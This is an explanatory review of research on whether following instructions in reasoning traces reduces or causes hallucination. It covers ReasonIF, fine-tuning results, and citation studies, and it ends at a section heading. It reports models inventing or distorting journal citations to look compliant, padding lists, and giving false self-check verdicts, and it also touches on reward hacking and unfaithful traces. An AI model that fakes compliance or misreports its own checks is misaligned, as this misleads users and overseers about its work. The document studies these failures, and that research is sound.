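# Hallucination and instruction following in the reasoning traces of large reasoning models

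## Reasoning traces, hallucinations and instructions

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples, and most leading models of 2026 can work this way. Traces often contain false or unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Models also often ignore instructions about how to reason, such as a word limit or a rule to use only the facts in a given document.

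Whether hallucination and failure to follow instructions occur together matters to anyone who trains or deploys these models. If reasoning traces that follow instructions also contain fewer hallucinations, then training a model to follow instructions in its trace should also improve accuracy somewhat. If following instructions sometimes leads a model to hallucinate, the same training could make hallucination worse.

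### The trace and the final answer

Ordinary language models can also write out their reasoning when prompted to, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to do this: putting a few worked examples in the prompt, or just adding "Let's think step by step". Its example asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has if golf balls make up half of a set of 16 and every second golf ball is blue. A model that writes down the steps first calculates that there are 8 golf balls, then that 4 of them are blue. A large reasoning model writes such steps without being prompted to.

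Reasoning models differ from earlier chat models in their training. Wang and colleagues point out that most have much the same structure as those chat models, and developers usually build them on top of one. Much of the further training is reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs so that the model produces more like them. DeepSeek-R1 popularized the verifiable reward, where a simple program checks the outcome and usually returns only right or wrong. The program does not grade the reasoning that leads to the outcome. Some developers instead use a process reward model, a second model that scores the reasoning step by step.

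Wang and colleagues write a reasoning model's output as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M produces a trace T and an answer A from a prompt x and a context C. In practice, the model outputs T and A as one stream of text, with markers at the start and end of the trace. A program can therefore split the text at the closing marker and check the trace and the final answer separately.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines large reasoning models more broadly, as any system that spends multi-step computation beyond direct generation. This includes systems that search over many samples or reason without showing it. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about instructions, since a reader can check whether reasoning obeyed a word limit only if it is written out.

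Outsiders often cannot see a model's full reasoning trace. A provider may show all of it, a summary, or nothing, and Yu and colleagues set out what an evaluator can do in each case. With a full trace, the evaluator can read the steps in order. With a summary, the evaluator can check the claims it includes but not the steps it omits. If the reasoning is hidden, the evaluator can still test the answer against outside evidence and inspect any recorded tool use, but cannot locate an error in the reasoning itself. Yu and colleagues' rule is to record such missing evidence as unknown, never as a finding of no errors.

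Summaries are even less useful for checking whether a model followed instructions about its reasoning. If a user asks a model to reason only in capital letters and the provider shows a summary in ordinary type, the user can't tell whether the trace was in capitals, because summarizing may have changed the lettering. Experiments on such instructions therefore need full traces, which mostly limits them to models with openly released weights. The results may not apply to the closed models that many people use.

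### What counts as a hallucination

Wang and colleagues use "hallucination" for responses that seem coherent and plausible but conflict with the input, the context or the facts. For Yu and colleagues it is generated content that lacks support under the task's stated frame of reference. Applied to the trace, the two definitions come to roughly the same thing. A trace hallucination is a statement in the reasoning trace that is false, or that nothing in the prompt, the supplied sources or valid inference supports. It can take several forms:

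- A false fact: the trace gives Sydney as the capital of Australia.
- A misread input: the prompt describes a network in which points A and B have no link, and the trace treats them as linked.
- An invalid inference: the trace gives 29 as the remainder when 1024 is divided by 33. The remainder is 1.
- Reuse of an earlier error: later lines of the same trace multiply by that 29.

The arithmetic comes from a real trace that Yu and colleagues work through. The trace contained three more wrong remainders, which were used in the later products, and the final answer agreed with this faulty working. Correcting only that answer would not have fixed the derivation. The network example is based on a finding they cite about graph colouring, a puzzle in which linked points must have different colours. Some models added links that were not in the prompt and then reasoned correctly from the wrong network,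 so a check of the logic alone would have missed the error.

Reasoning traces are hard to label because they record work in progress. A line such as "suppose x is 3" asserts nothing, so it cannot be a hallucination even if x turns out to be 5. A false claim that the model corrects two lines later counts as a hallucination under the definition, though it may not harm the answer. Yu and colleagues therefore record reuse only where a later step depends on the error, and do not count an error that the model mentions and then drops as reuse.

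Two members of the same laboratory independently applied such labels to 48 full traces for Yu and colleagues. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.65 for unsupported premises, 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.86 for reuse. They placed the first error at the same point in 41 of the 48 traces. This agreement is respectable, but both worked from traces already divided into steps, and people can also disagree about where to divide them.

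### True, supported and faithful

Yu and colleagues use "factuality" for whether a statement is true and "source faithfulness" for whether the source supports it. If a user asks for a summary of a company report and the model adds the chief executive's correct age from memory, the addition is factual, but the report does not support it. Whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the task. It does if the user has restricted the model to the report. If the question is open, a claim only has to be true, and failing to find a source for it does not show that it is false.

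Process faithfulness is a separate property, which a trace has when the displayed reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer. For example, a user might ask a multiple-choice chemistry question and mention that a friend picked B. The model might choose B because of that remark and still produce a trace of true statements about chemistry that ends at B. That trace would be unfaithful even though every statement in it is true. A trace can also be both faithful and hallucinated, since a model may really have relied on the wrong remainder of 29 that its trace shows.

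Yu and colleagues hold that testing process faithfulness takes an intervention, in which a premise or a step is changed to see whether the answer changes, because reading the text more carefully won't settle the question. They also distinguish hallucination from deception, which requires evidence of strategic misrepresentation, since a false sentence in a trace is not evidence of intent.

### How much hallucination rates vary

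Most published hallucination rates concern answers. A prominent current example comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The benchmark consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, with no penalty for declining to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model did not attempt. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know.

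Leading models differ widely in this rate. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings, which allow the most reasoning. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, also at maximum effort.

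These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, which is between four and five wrong answers per hundred questions. These rates cannot be compared with those from before October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) removed public questions and questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised others.

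The benchmark grades only the final answer, not the reasoning trace. If a model wrote three false recollections in its trace, then doubted them and declined to answer, the question would be marked as not attempted, while a model that reasoned soundly until an error in the last line would be marked wrong. The spread from 4% to 59% shows that models with broadly similar abilities can differ greatly in how readily they guess, but it doesn't show how much false content their traces contain.

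### Instructions about reasoning

Instructions can also apply to the trace or to the answer. Trace adherence means that the reasoning trace follows instructions about how to reason, and answer adherence means that the final answer follows the instructions given for it. If a user asks for everything in capitals and the model reasons in ordinary capitalization but answers in capitals, it has answer adherence without trace adherence.

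Tests of instruction following have usually checked the output the user receives. IFBench, for example, has 58 kinds of output constraint that a program can verify. ReasonIF instead tests whether the reasoning trace follows instructions. The usual measure is an instruction-following score, which is the share of outputs that pass an automatic check for the given instruction.

The link between hallucinating and breaking an instruction depends a good deal on whether the instruction concerns form or content. Form instructions govern the format of the text, such as capitals only, a word limit, or a structured data format like JSON. Content instructions govern what the model may say or use, such as "rely only on the facts in this passage". Programs can easily check form instructions, and a trace can break one without stating anything false. With content instructions, the two failures can overlap.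 If a trace uses an outside fact after the user has ruled out outside facts, it breaks the instruction and also makes a statement that the permitted source does not support. Any study that relied on such instructions would find the failures linked partly because of how it had defined them. Some taxonomies count every broken instruction as a hallucination, which would make the two linked by definition.

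A small example keeps the two apart. A user asks for 17 + 26 and tells the model to reason in under five words. There are four possibilities:

| Reasoning trace | Obeys the limit? | Hallucinates? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tens 30, units 13. | Yes | No |
| Tens 30, units 12. | Yes | Yes |
| Adding the tens gives 30, adding 7 and 6 gives 13, so the total is 43. | No | No |
| Adding the tens gives 30, adding 7 and 6 gives 12, so the total is 42. | No | Yes |

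A word counter can fill in the middle column, and it would give the same result for "units 13" and "units 12". Filling in the last column requires a person or program that can add. Neither column determines the final answer. A model might write "units 12" and still answer 43, and checking only the answer would then miss the error in the trace.

The long traces also contain more claims than the short ones. The last trace in the table has two errors, the incorrect addition and the total that reuses it, while its four-word counterpart has one. An empty trace would meet the word limit and contain no false claims. A word limit might therefore reduce the number of hallucinations in a trace just by leaving less room for them, without improving how the model reasons.

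### The question and three views of it

Suppose researchers sorted traces in this way and found hallucinations in 10 of 100 traces that followed the instruction and in 30 of 100 that did not. The two failures would be associated, but this would not show that following the instruction had prevented any hallucinations. Hard questions might make a model more likely both to lose track of its instructions and to err, which could produce the gap even if neither failure affected the other. A third factor that affects both failures, and so can make them look linked, is called a confounder. No published study appears to have labelled both failures in the same traces, so the evidence on how they are related is mostly indirect.

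There are three main views of how instruction following relates to hallucination in reasoning traces. The first is that following instructions reduces hallucination, because a model that keeps to its instructions while reasoning also keeps closer to what the prompt and the sources support. The second is that following instructions can cause hallucination, as when a model can meet an instruction only by inventing something. The third is that following instructions and avoiding hallucination are mostly separate problems, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

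## The case that following instructions during reasoning reduces hallucination

In *ReasonIF*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that following instructions during reasoning makes models easier to control and inspect while "reducing risks of undesirable shortcuts, hallucinations, or reward hacking within reasoning traces". Reward hacking means earning a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

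Kwon and colleagues claim that following instructions during reasoning reduces hallucination, but they do not measure this effect. They record whether each trace follows its instruction and whether each final answer is correct, but do not label the statements inside a trace as true or false. The conference version (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the same claim in its abstract. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeat it in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, citing ReasonIF, and do not measure it either. The case for the claim therefore depends on an argument and some indirect evidence.

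### Why following instructions might help

The argument is strongest where the instruction makes a trace easier to check. If a user asks for reasoning in structured steps, or for a citation with each piece of evidence, a program can check the trace for logic and consistency. For example, an analyst might give a model a company report and ask it to reason in numbered steps, citing the paragraph each step relies on. If the trace complies, the analyst can look up each cited paragraph and see that an invented sales figure isn't there. The same figure would be much harder to find in twenty pages of loose prose. The benefit comes when someone discards the faulty trace, asks for another, or trains the model on traces that passed the check, since the instruction itself doesn't stop the model from inventing the figure.

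Some instructions also limit what a model can make up. A model that follows "use only the facts in this passage" cannot add facts it recalls imperfectly from training. For instructions about content, like this one, the claim that following instructions reduces hallucination is close to true by definition.

Following instructions and avoiding false statements may also depend on the same ability. A reasoning model has to keep track of its prompt over thousands of words. If it is using commas by the tenth paragraph after the user asked for none, it may also get one of the numbers in the question wrong. Following instructions in the trace would then be a useful sign of careful reasoning, but training a model to leave out commas would not make it more accurate with the numbers.

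Showing that training for adherence would help takes an experiment that raises adherence and measures the effect on errors, not just a correlation between adherence and accuracy. Kwon and colleagues report both, but they measure error only by the accuracy of the final answer, which is a rough proxy for hallucination in the trace.

### The ReasonIF benchmark

ReasonIF has 300 questions, each paired with one instruction about how to reason. The questions come from five existing datasets: GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems (53 questions); the American mathematics competitions AMC (54) and AIME (61); GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions (73); and ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions (59). There are six types of instruction:

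- Language: reason only in a named language, such as Chinese or French (52 questions).
- Word limit: reason in fewer than a given number of words (53).
- Disclaimer: end the reasoning with an exact phrase, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI" (49).
- JSON: wrap the reasoning in JSON format (47).
- Capitals: reason in English and in capital letters only (43).
- Commas: use no commas (56).

Five of the types need only a short script that looks for particular strings or patterns. For the language instructions, Kwon and colleagues use a language-identification program. The instruction-following score is the average result of these checks:

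IFS = (1/n) Σ g(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Here n is the number of questions, xᵢ is the i-th instruction and ŷᵢ is the model's output. The checker g returns 1 if the relevant part of the output follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The formula can score the trace or the final answer, depending on which part g is applied to.

A model can sometimes pass while ignoring the instruction. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 require English, so a model that always reasons in English would score 27% on that type. Kwon and colleagues set each word limit at the 20th percentile of the lengths of a model's traces without any instruction, so a model that ignored the limit would still meet it about one time in five. The limits in the released dataset come from GPT-OSS-120B, which usually writes the shortest traces of the models they tested, so the other models should pass by accident less often.

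All six instructions concern form, so a trace of invented facts written in capital letters would pass the capitals check. A word limit leaves room for fewer statements, and JSON can make steps easier to separate, but most of the benchmark has little to do with checking claims or ruling out invented ones. It is better suited to testing whether adherence is a sign of careful reasoning.

### How often traces comply

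Kwon and colleagues tested six open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from it, GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3-235B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran every question in two versions, one that applied the instruction to the trace and one that asked the model to write its reasoning in the answer, between two tags, and applied the instruction there. The two versions differed only in the location of the reasoning.

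The mean IFS was 15.6% for traces and 57.3% for answers. Qwen3-235B scored highest on both, with 25.0% and 78.7%. No trace from the six models passed the JSON check or the capitals check, although GPT-OSS-120B followed 75% of the JSON instructions in its answers. Trace scores were higher for language instructions. DeepSeek-R1 had a perfect score, but the weakest models scored just over 27%, about what they would get by always reasoning in English.

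The models often mention the instruction in their reasoning and still don't follow it. In one example, a prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to reason in fewer than five words and asked for 10 + 5. The answer was correct, but the trace broke the limit in its first sentence, which was about the user wanting fewer than five words. Scores also did not change significantly when Kwon and colleagues made the wording clearer by telling three models exactly which markers enclosed the reasoning.

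Most open models tested in late 2026 are still bad at following instructions about their reasoning traces. Yakovleva and colleagues reran ReasonIF in November 2026 and found that Qwen3-32B complied in 13% of traces and Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, a newer model from Nvidia, in 8%. Both scored zero on the JSON and capitals instructions. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) used a different set of eight trace instructions and measured average compliance of about 50% for GLM-5.2, 8% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for OLMo-3.1-32B. The rate for GLM-5.2 suggests that poor compliance is avoidable in reasoning models.

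Rates this low make the hallucination claim hard to test. At 15.6%, a model produces about 47 compliant traces from 300 questions, and some of those comply by accident. None come from the 90 questions with JSON or capitals instructions, which are two of the six instruction types. Even if someone labelled every hallucination in every ReasonIF trace, there would be few compliant traces to compare with the rest.

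### Accuracy and adherence across five datasets

The main statistical evidence for a link is a correlation between answer accuracy and trace IFS, which Kwon and colleagues calculated for each model across the five datasets. They expected it to be near zero if the two abilities were unrelated, because they had assigned the instructions at random. It was positive for all six models, with a mean of 0.784.

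They also calculated partial correlations that adjust for reasoning length, because length varies between datasets and longer traces tend to follow instructions less often. The middle column below adds the probability of getting a correlation at least that far from zero if accuracy and adherence were unrelated, using the standard test for five data points.

| Model | Correlation | Probability if unrelated | Correlation adjusted for length |
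| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.991 | 0.1% | 0.990 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.928 | 2% | 0.925 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.863 | 6% | 0.335 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.768 | 13% | 0.790 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.768 | 13% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.387 | 52% | 0.101 |

Each of these correlations comes from only five points, one per dataset, so it has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the correlations for GPT-OSS-20B and the distilled DeepSeek model do. The paper's main text gives 0.863 as the highest value, but that covers only the four models plotted there, and the two larger values are in the appendix. Adjusting for length uses up some of the little information available and raises the threshold to 0.95, which only GPT-OSS-20B reaches.

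A correlation that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and all six correlations are positive. But the six results aren't independent. Every model answered the same questions with the same instructions, so any quirk of the five datasets would tend to show up in all six correlations. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than six independent positive results, which would be quite strong.

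The random assignment of instructions could produce one such quirk. A dataset with 54 questions should receive about nine language instructions on average. If it received twelve by chance, DeepSeek-R1, which passes all of them, could score more than five points higher on that dataset. Other models that do best on language instructions would also score higher.

The limit on output length could also create a link between the two measures. Kwon and colleagues stopped each output at 16,384 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A trace that reached this limit would have no closing disclaimer and no final answer, so it would fail on both measures.

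A more basic problem with comparing whole datasets is that the difficulty of the questions could account for the whole correlation. Suppose a model follows 30% of instructions and gets 95% of answers right on an easy dataset, but follows 10% and gets 50% right on a hard one. Adherence and accuracy rise together across the two datasets, even if the traces that follow the instruction are no more accurate within each dataset than the traces that ignore it. Kwon and colleagues interpret the correlation in terms of difficulty, saying that models follow instructions less often as problems get harder. They do not argue that following instructions makes the answers more accurate.

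A better test would compare compliant and non-compliant traces within a single dataset. This would need no new experiment, because the scripts already record both results for every question. It would still measure wrong answers rather than false statements in the trace.

### A second attempt

Kwon and colleagues also tried to raise adherence directly. When a trace broke its instruction, they showed the model that trace, told it that the reasoning had not followed the instructions, and had it answer again. They kept the first output when the trace complied.

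Trace IFS rose by 16.6 points on average, and by 23.7 points for DeepSeek-R1. It could not have fallen, because only failed traces got another try. Accuracy also rose, although the feedback was aimed at adherence and never mentioned whether the answer was right. This increase in accuracy fits the first view better than any other ReasonIF result.

But besides asking the model to follow the instruction, the intervention gave it a second try at the question with its earlier reasoning in view. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this reasoning, which was often partly successful, may have helped the model give a better answer, and they say they cannot identify a single cause. Researchers could test this with a control group of models that get a second try and their earlier trace but no mention of the instruction. If accuracy rose just as much, following the instruction would have contributed nothing.

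The gain in IFS is also less meaningful than it looks. On the second try, models often wrote shorter traces because they were reviewing a conversation instead of solving a problem from scratch. Shorter traces made it easier to meet word limits, where scores improved most. Kwon and colleagues warn that a high IFS in this setting does not necessarily mean better performance. Every model still followed fewer than 45% of its instructions.

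### Training models to comply

Training offers a more direct test of whether better adherence makes answers more accurate. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of compliant reasoning. They collected the model's own traces for a separate set of prompts and edited them to fit the instructions. Simple rules handled the capitals, commas, JSON and disclaimers, while another model, GPT-4o, translated or shortened traces where necessary. They measured the results after 238 examples and again after a further 715:

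| GPT-OSS-20B | Trace IFS | Answer accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| After 238 examples | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| After 953 examples | 0.44 | 0.68 |

GPT-OSS-20B's adherence quadrupled while its accuracy fell by nine points. On 300 questions, the first drop amounts to about 12 more wrong answers, which could be chance, but the full drop amounts to about 27, which is harder to explain by chance. This model also had the near-perfect correlation of 0.991 across datasets. If following instructions made its answers accurate, accuracy should have risen with adherence, but it fell. The correlation evidently did not predict what would happen when training changed the model's adherence.

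Kwon and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to overfitting, meaning the model adapted too closely to training examples unlike the test questions. Overfitting could have outweighed a small benefit from better adherence, so the experiment does not show that following instructions is useless or harmful.

There is also little reason to expect this training to reduce hallucination. Capitalizing a trace or deleting its commas does not change its claims, so a false statement in the original trace stays in the training example. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), published by the evaluation group METR, built similar training data for four open models and made the JSON examples by placing the whole trace in a single field called "reasoning". Adherence rose in all four models, but the effects on accuracy were mixed.

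Yakovleva and colleagues used a gentler method. An editor finds the first place where a trace breaks its instruction and replaces a short piece of text, averaging less than two tokens. The model continues from the corrected text, the editor fixes any further violation, and training targets only the replacements. The most effective version, in which the editor keeps correcting the model's latest outputs during training, raised adherence on ReasonIF from 13% to 97% for Qwen3-32B and from 8% to 96% for Nemotron.

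Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only slightly, from 96% to 95% on the ReasonIF questions and from 61% to 59% on 400 olympiad-level problems. Training the same model on complete GPT-5 traces instead brought adherence to a similar level, 92%, but cut the olympiad score to 43%. The effect on accuracy seems to depend much more on the training method than on the level of adherence.

This weakens the idea that better adherence improves reasoning in general. Adherence rose by 84 points, but accuracy on olympiad problems did not improve, even though it had plenty of room to. However, Yakovleva and colleagues removed the reasoning instructions when they measured accuracy, so their figures show only how the training affected the model. When an instruction is present, a trace that follows it might still be more reliable than one that doesn't. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*,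 also found that simple interventions could partly restore instruction following, with some loss of reasoning performance.

### Instructions about content and checking

Better evidence for the first view comes from research on privacy. In *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to follow instructions in their traces, then tested whether the traces leaked private data. For training, they had another model rewrite the reasoning in solutions to school arithmetic problems to fit an instruction, such as using bullet points, writing in the voice of Albert Einstein, or working by elimination. At test time, they used separate add-on weights for the trace and the answer so that improving one would not worsen the other.

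One of their tests gives the model a secret protected by a password and tells it not to write either in its reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model followed this rule in 12% of traces before training and 90% afterwards. Five of the six models improved on this test, while the smallest fell from 26% to 22%. All six improved on another test, which uses real user requests containing details such as names and locations.

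The training instructions covered format, style and the type of reasoning, but their effect carried over to a rule about content. This supports the idea that following different kinds of instruction draws on a shared ability, and makes it more plausible that the training would have a similar effect on rules such as "use only the facts in this passage".

It does not show that the effect extends to hallucination. A password leaked in a trace is accurate and comes straight from the prompt, so the model only has to leave out a string it was given. To avoid a false statement, the model has to be able to tell that the statement is false, and practice at following instructions may not help with that.

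The same training also made the models worse at mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model's score fell from 45% to 28% on a set of maths problems, and Puerto and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between trace adherence and maths accuracy. The ReasonIF correlations have the opposite sign, but the two findings are compatible because the sign depends on what makes adherence vary. Kwon and colleagues compared easy and hard datasets for a single model, whereas Puerto and colleagues included models that they had trained to be more compliant.

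An instruction to check one's own work is more relevant to the argument for easier checking. In a separate experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues taught Qwen3-32B to draft an answer in its trace, review the draft against the user's requirements, mark each requirement as a pass or a fail, and revise the draft if necessary. The requirements concerned the answer's wording, such as avoiding a forbidden word. Before training, the model never completed this procedure when told to, and afterwards it did in 92% of responses.

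On prompts with one requirement, of a type covered in training, the share of answers that met it rose from 85% to 96%. Seven of those 11 points came from instructing the model to use the procedure, and the other four from the training alone. The procedure brought no improvement on types of requirement that the training had not covered. The editor had also corrected mistaken reviews during training, so some of the gain may reflect better judgement and not just better adherence.

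Even then, the model missed most of the errors in its reviews. Of 631 first drafts that broke a requirement, it flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so it repaired about one faulty draft in nine. When the model checks a draft that contains a forbidden word and passes it, it has followed the instruction to check, but its trace contains a false statement about the result. Instructions to check a draft can reduce errors, but only those the model can detect.

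## The case that following instructions can cause hallucination

A model that detects a problem may still not report it. Suppose a user asks for ten journal articles on a topic, and the model knows of only four, along with many conference papers. It could break the instruction by including conference papers, stop at four and explain why, or invent six more journal articles. Only the last response would look like full compliance.

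On the second view of how instruction following relates to hallucination, a model that can't meet an instruction with what it knows is more likely to make something up if it tries to comply. Reasoning could make this worse. If a user asks for papers that meet some restriction, a model that answers straight away may lose track of the restriction and name papers it remembers, while a model that reasons first is more likely to keep the restriction in mind and look for papers that fit it. The argument applies mainly to instructions about content, since a model can follow a formatting instruction, such as writing in capitals, without making anything up.

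### Journal articles in a conference field

*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models had to name ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, such as diffusion models and federated learning. Researchers on these topics publish mostly at conferences, so most of the famous papers don't qualify. The models couldn't search for papers, but they had to give the journal name, volume, issue and page numbers for each article. The prompt ended with "All fields must be filled in."

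GPT-5.2 ran with medium reasoning and with none. Gemini ran at its high and minimal settings, because Google doesn't let users turn its reasoning off completely. Twenty undergraduates then searched for each title on Google Scholar, and Niimi checked their results. Each column below covers 250 citations:

| | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini, minimal | Gemini, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
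| Violation: real paper, not in a journal | 187 (74.8%) | 33 (13.2%) | 165 (66.0%) | 65 (26.0%) |
| Distortion: real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 12 (4.8%) | 27 (10.8%) | 17 (6.8%) | 32 (12.8%) |
| Fabrication: no such paper | 20 (8.0%) | 27 (10.8%) | 15 (6.0%) | 30 (12.0%) |
| None of these | 31 (12.4%) | 163 (65.2%) | 53 (21.2%) | 123 (49.2%) |

The fabrication percentages follow from the counts, because the paper also prints 8.8% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which doesn't match 20 out of 250.

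With reasoning, both models broke the journal restriction much less often, but they also distorted and fabricated more papers. In the clearest example of distortion, a model with reasoning cited Autoformer, a well-known 2021 NeurIPS paper on forecasting. It gave the right authors, title and year, but placed the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, with a false volume, issue and page range. Someone who searched for the title would find a real paper and might not check further. Without reasoning, a model correctly cited Informer, a similar forecasting paper, as a conference paper, although this broke the instruction.

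Of the 57 fabricated papers that the two models produced with reasoning, 25 were surveys. A model can easily invent a plausible survey by adding "a review" to the name of almost any topic.

### How much of the compliance was false

Most of the extra compliance that came with reasoning was genuine. Niimi's conclusion that reasoning models swap honest violations for distortions that are harder to detect describes only a minority of the change. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 produced 154 fewer violations but only 22 more distortions and fabrications. The other 132 fall in the last row of the table, which should consist of real journal articles, some with minor errors. For Gemini, violations fell by 100, distortions and fabrications rose by 30, and the last row grew by 70. Even so, distorted or fabricated citations rose from 32 to 54 for GPT-5.2 and from 32 to 62 for Gemini.

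Whether the models hallucinated more overall depends on what counts as a hallucination. Niimi also scored each citation for accuracy regardless of the journal restriction, giving 2 for a correct citation, 1 for a real paper with some wrong details and 0 for a fabrication. With reasoning, the average score rose from 1.48 to 1.56 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 1.57 to 1.37 for Gemini. If any false detail makes a citation a hallucination, hallucinated citations fell from 110 to 84 for GPT-5.2 and rose from 92 to 127 for Gemini. GPT-5.2's drop in small errors outweighed its rise in distortions and fabrications.

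The statistical evidence is also weaker for fabrication than for distortion. GPT-5.2's increase of seven fabrications could easily be due to chance, while Gemini's increase of 15 is significant at the 5% level. Niimi's significance tests treat the 250 citations as independent, but they came in 25 lists of ten, and a model that invents one paper on a topic may be more likely to invent another. The tests therefore probably understate the uncertainty.

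A bigger limitation is that Niimi varied the amount of reasoning but not the instruction. Without a comparison in which the models could list any paper, we can't tell how many of the fabrications the journal restriction caused. The prompt also gave the models no way to decline. They could report low confidence in a citation, but they couldn't leave a field empty or add an explanation. All 25 topics came from computer science, where the restriction rules out an unusually large share of the important work.

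Niimi did not examine the reasoning traces, so the false citations are visible only in the answers. A model might have wrongly recalled in its trace that Autoformer was a journal article, which would be a trace hallucination. Or it might have correctly noted that Autoformer appeared at NeurIPS and that the user wanted journals, then made up a journal in its answer, in which case every statement in the trace could be true. The experiment supports the claim that reasoning can lead to false compliance, but it can't show that the traces contained more hallucinations.

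It also does not show that reasoning makes these models less honest in general. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), which used a different kind of test, found that reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more honest in its responses to dilemmas.

### Changing the instruction instead

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, provide the missing comparison, though for a different restriction. They gave four models 144 questions from six subject groups, including medicine and the humanities, and asked for a paragraph with five citations from memory. In another version, every cited work had to come from a range of years, usually about five years long and always ending in 2025. A program looked for each citation in two scholarly databases.

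The models nearly always obeyed the date restriction, with at most 2.6% of citations outside the range. But the share of citations that the program could confirm fell from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. Some unconfirmed citations are real, since the databases have gaps. When Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of the unclear cases by hand, 16 were fabricated and 4 were real.

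This extends the result beyond computer science and shows that the instruction itself can make the citations worse, probably because it directed the models towards recent papers, which they had seen less of in training. An instruction to write a survey with eight citations, however, raised Claude Sonnet's share of confirmed citations to 48%. Not every instruction therefore makes a model more likely to invent citations, and the risk seems greatest when following the instruction requires knowledge the model lacks.

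Reasoning isn't necessary for this kind of false compliance either. GPT-4o and the two open-weight models in the study predate large reasoning models, and they still followed the date restriction while inventing papers. A date restriction may be easier to follow than a journal restriction because the model only has to write a suitable year.

A model can also falsely comply by giving real material the wrong label, as in the false Autoformer citation. In *Padding to k*, Paudel (2026) had models extract lists, such as all the requests in a document, with a required minimum number of entries. Most models padded their lists to reach the minimum, largely with real text from the document that wasn't what the user had asked for.

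### Forcing a model to think in another language

The experiments on citations measure compliance only in the answer. Research on the language of reasoning measures it in the trace. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, gave six open reasoning models maths and science questions in 11 languages and told them which language to think in. The models often switched to English or Chinese anyway. Qi and colleagues then inserted a sentence at the start of the trace, in the required language, announcing that the model would think in that language. This raised compliance sharply. For the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the averages across languages were:

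| Questions | Traces in the required language | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME (competition maths) | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| MGSM (school maths) | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |

All six models became less accurate on the two harder sets. On school maths, the 32-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy, though it already complied with 94% of those instructions before the intervention. Training a smaller model on 100 or 250 examples per language also improved compliance but reduced accuracy somewhat. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another family of models. The method that brought compliance close to 100% also gave the worst accuracy, but the difference was usually only one or two points in languages common in the training data.

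These results fit the broader argument that an instruction does most harm when the model lacks the ability to follow it well. They also show that a model is more likely to answer correctly when it ignores an instruction to think in Swahili and reasons in English, so its accuracy before the intervention is partly due to disobedience. To account for this, *ExpLang* (2026) also calculates accuracy for compliant traces alone. Its training method, which lets a model learn to choose among thinking languages, kept compliance close to its maximum and still outperformed the comparison models, so compliance does not have to reduce accuracy.

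Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination, either. A model that reasons in an unfamiliar language might make false statements, but it might also just fail to find a solution. Likewise, the drop in accuracy when Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B may not reflect an increase in hallucination.

### An older trade-off in training

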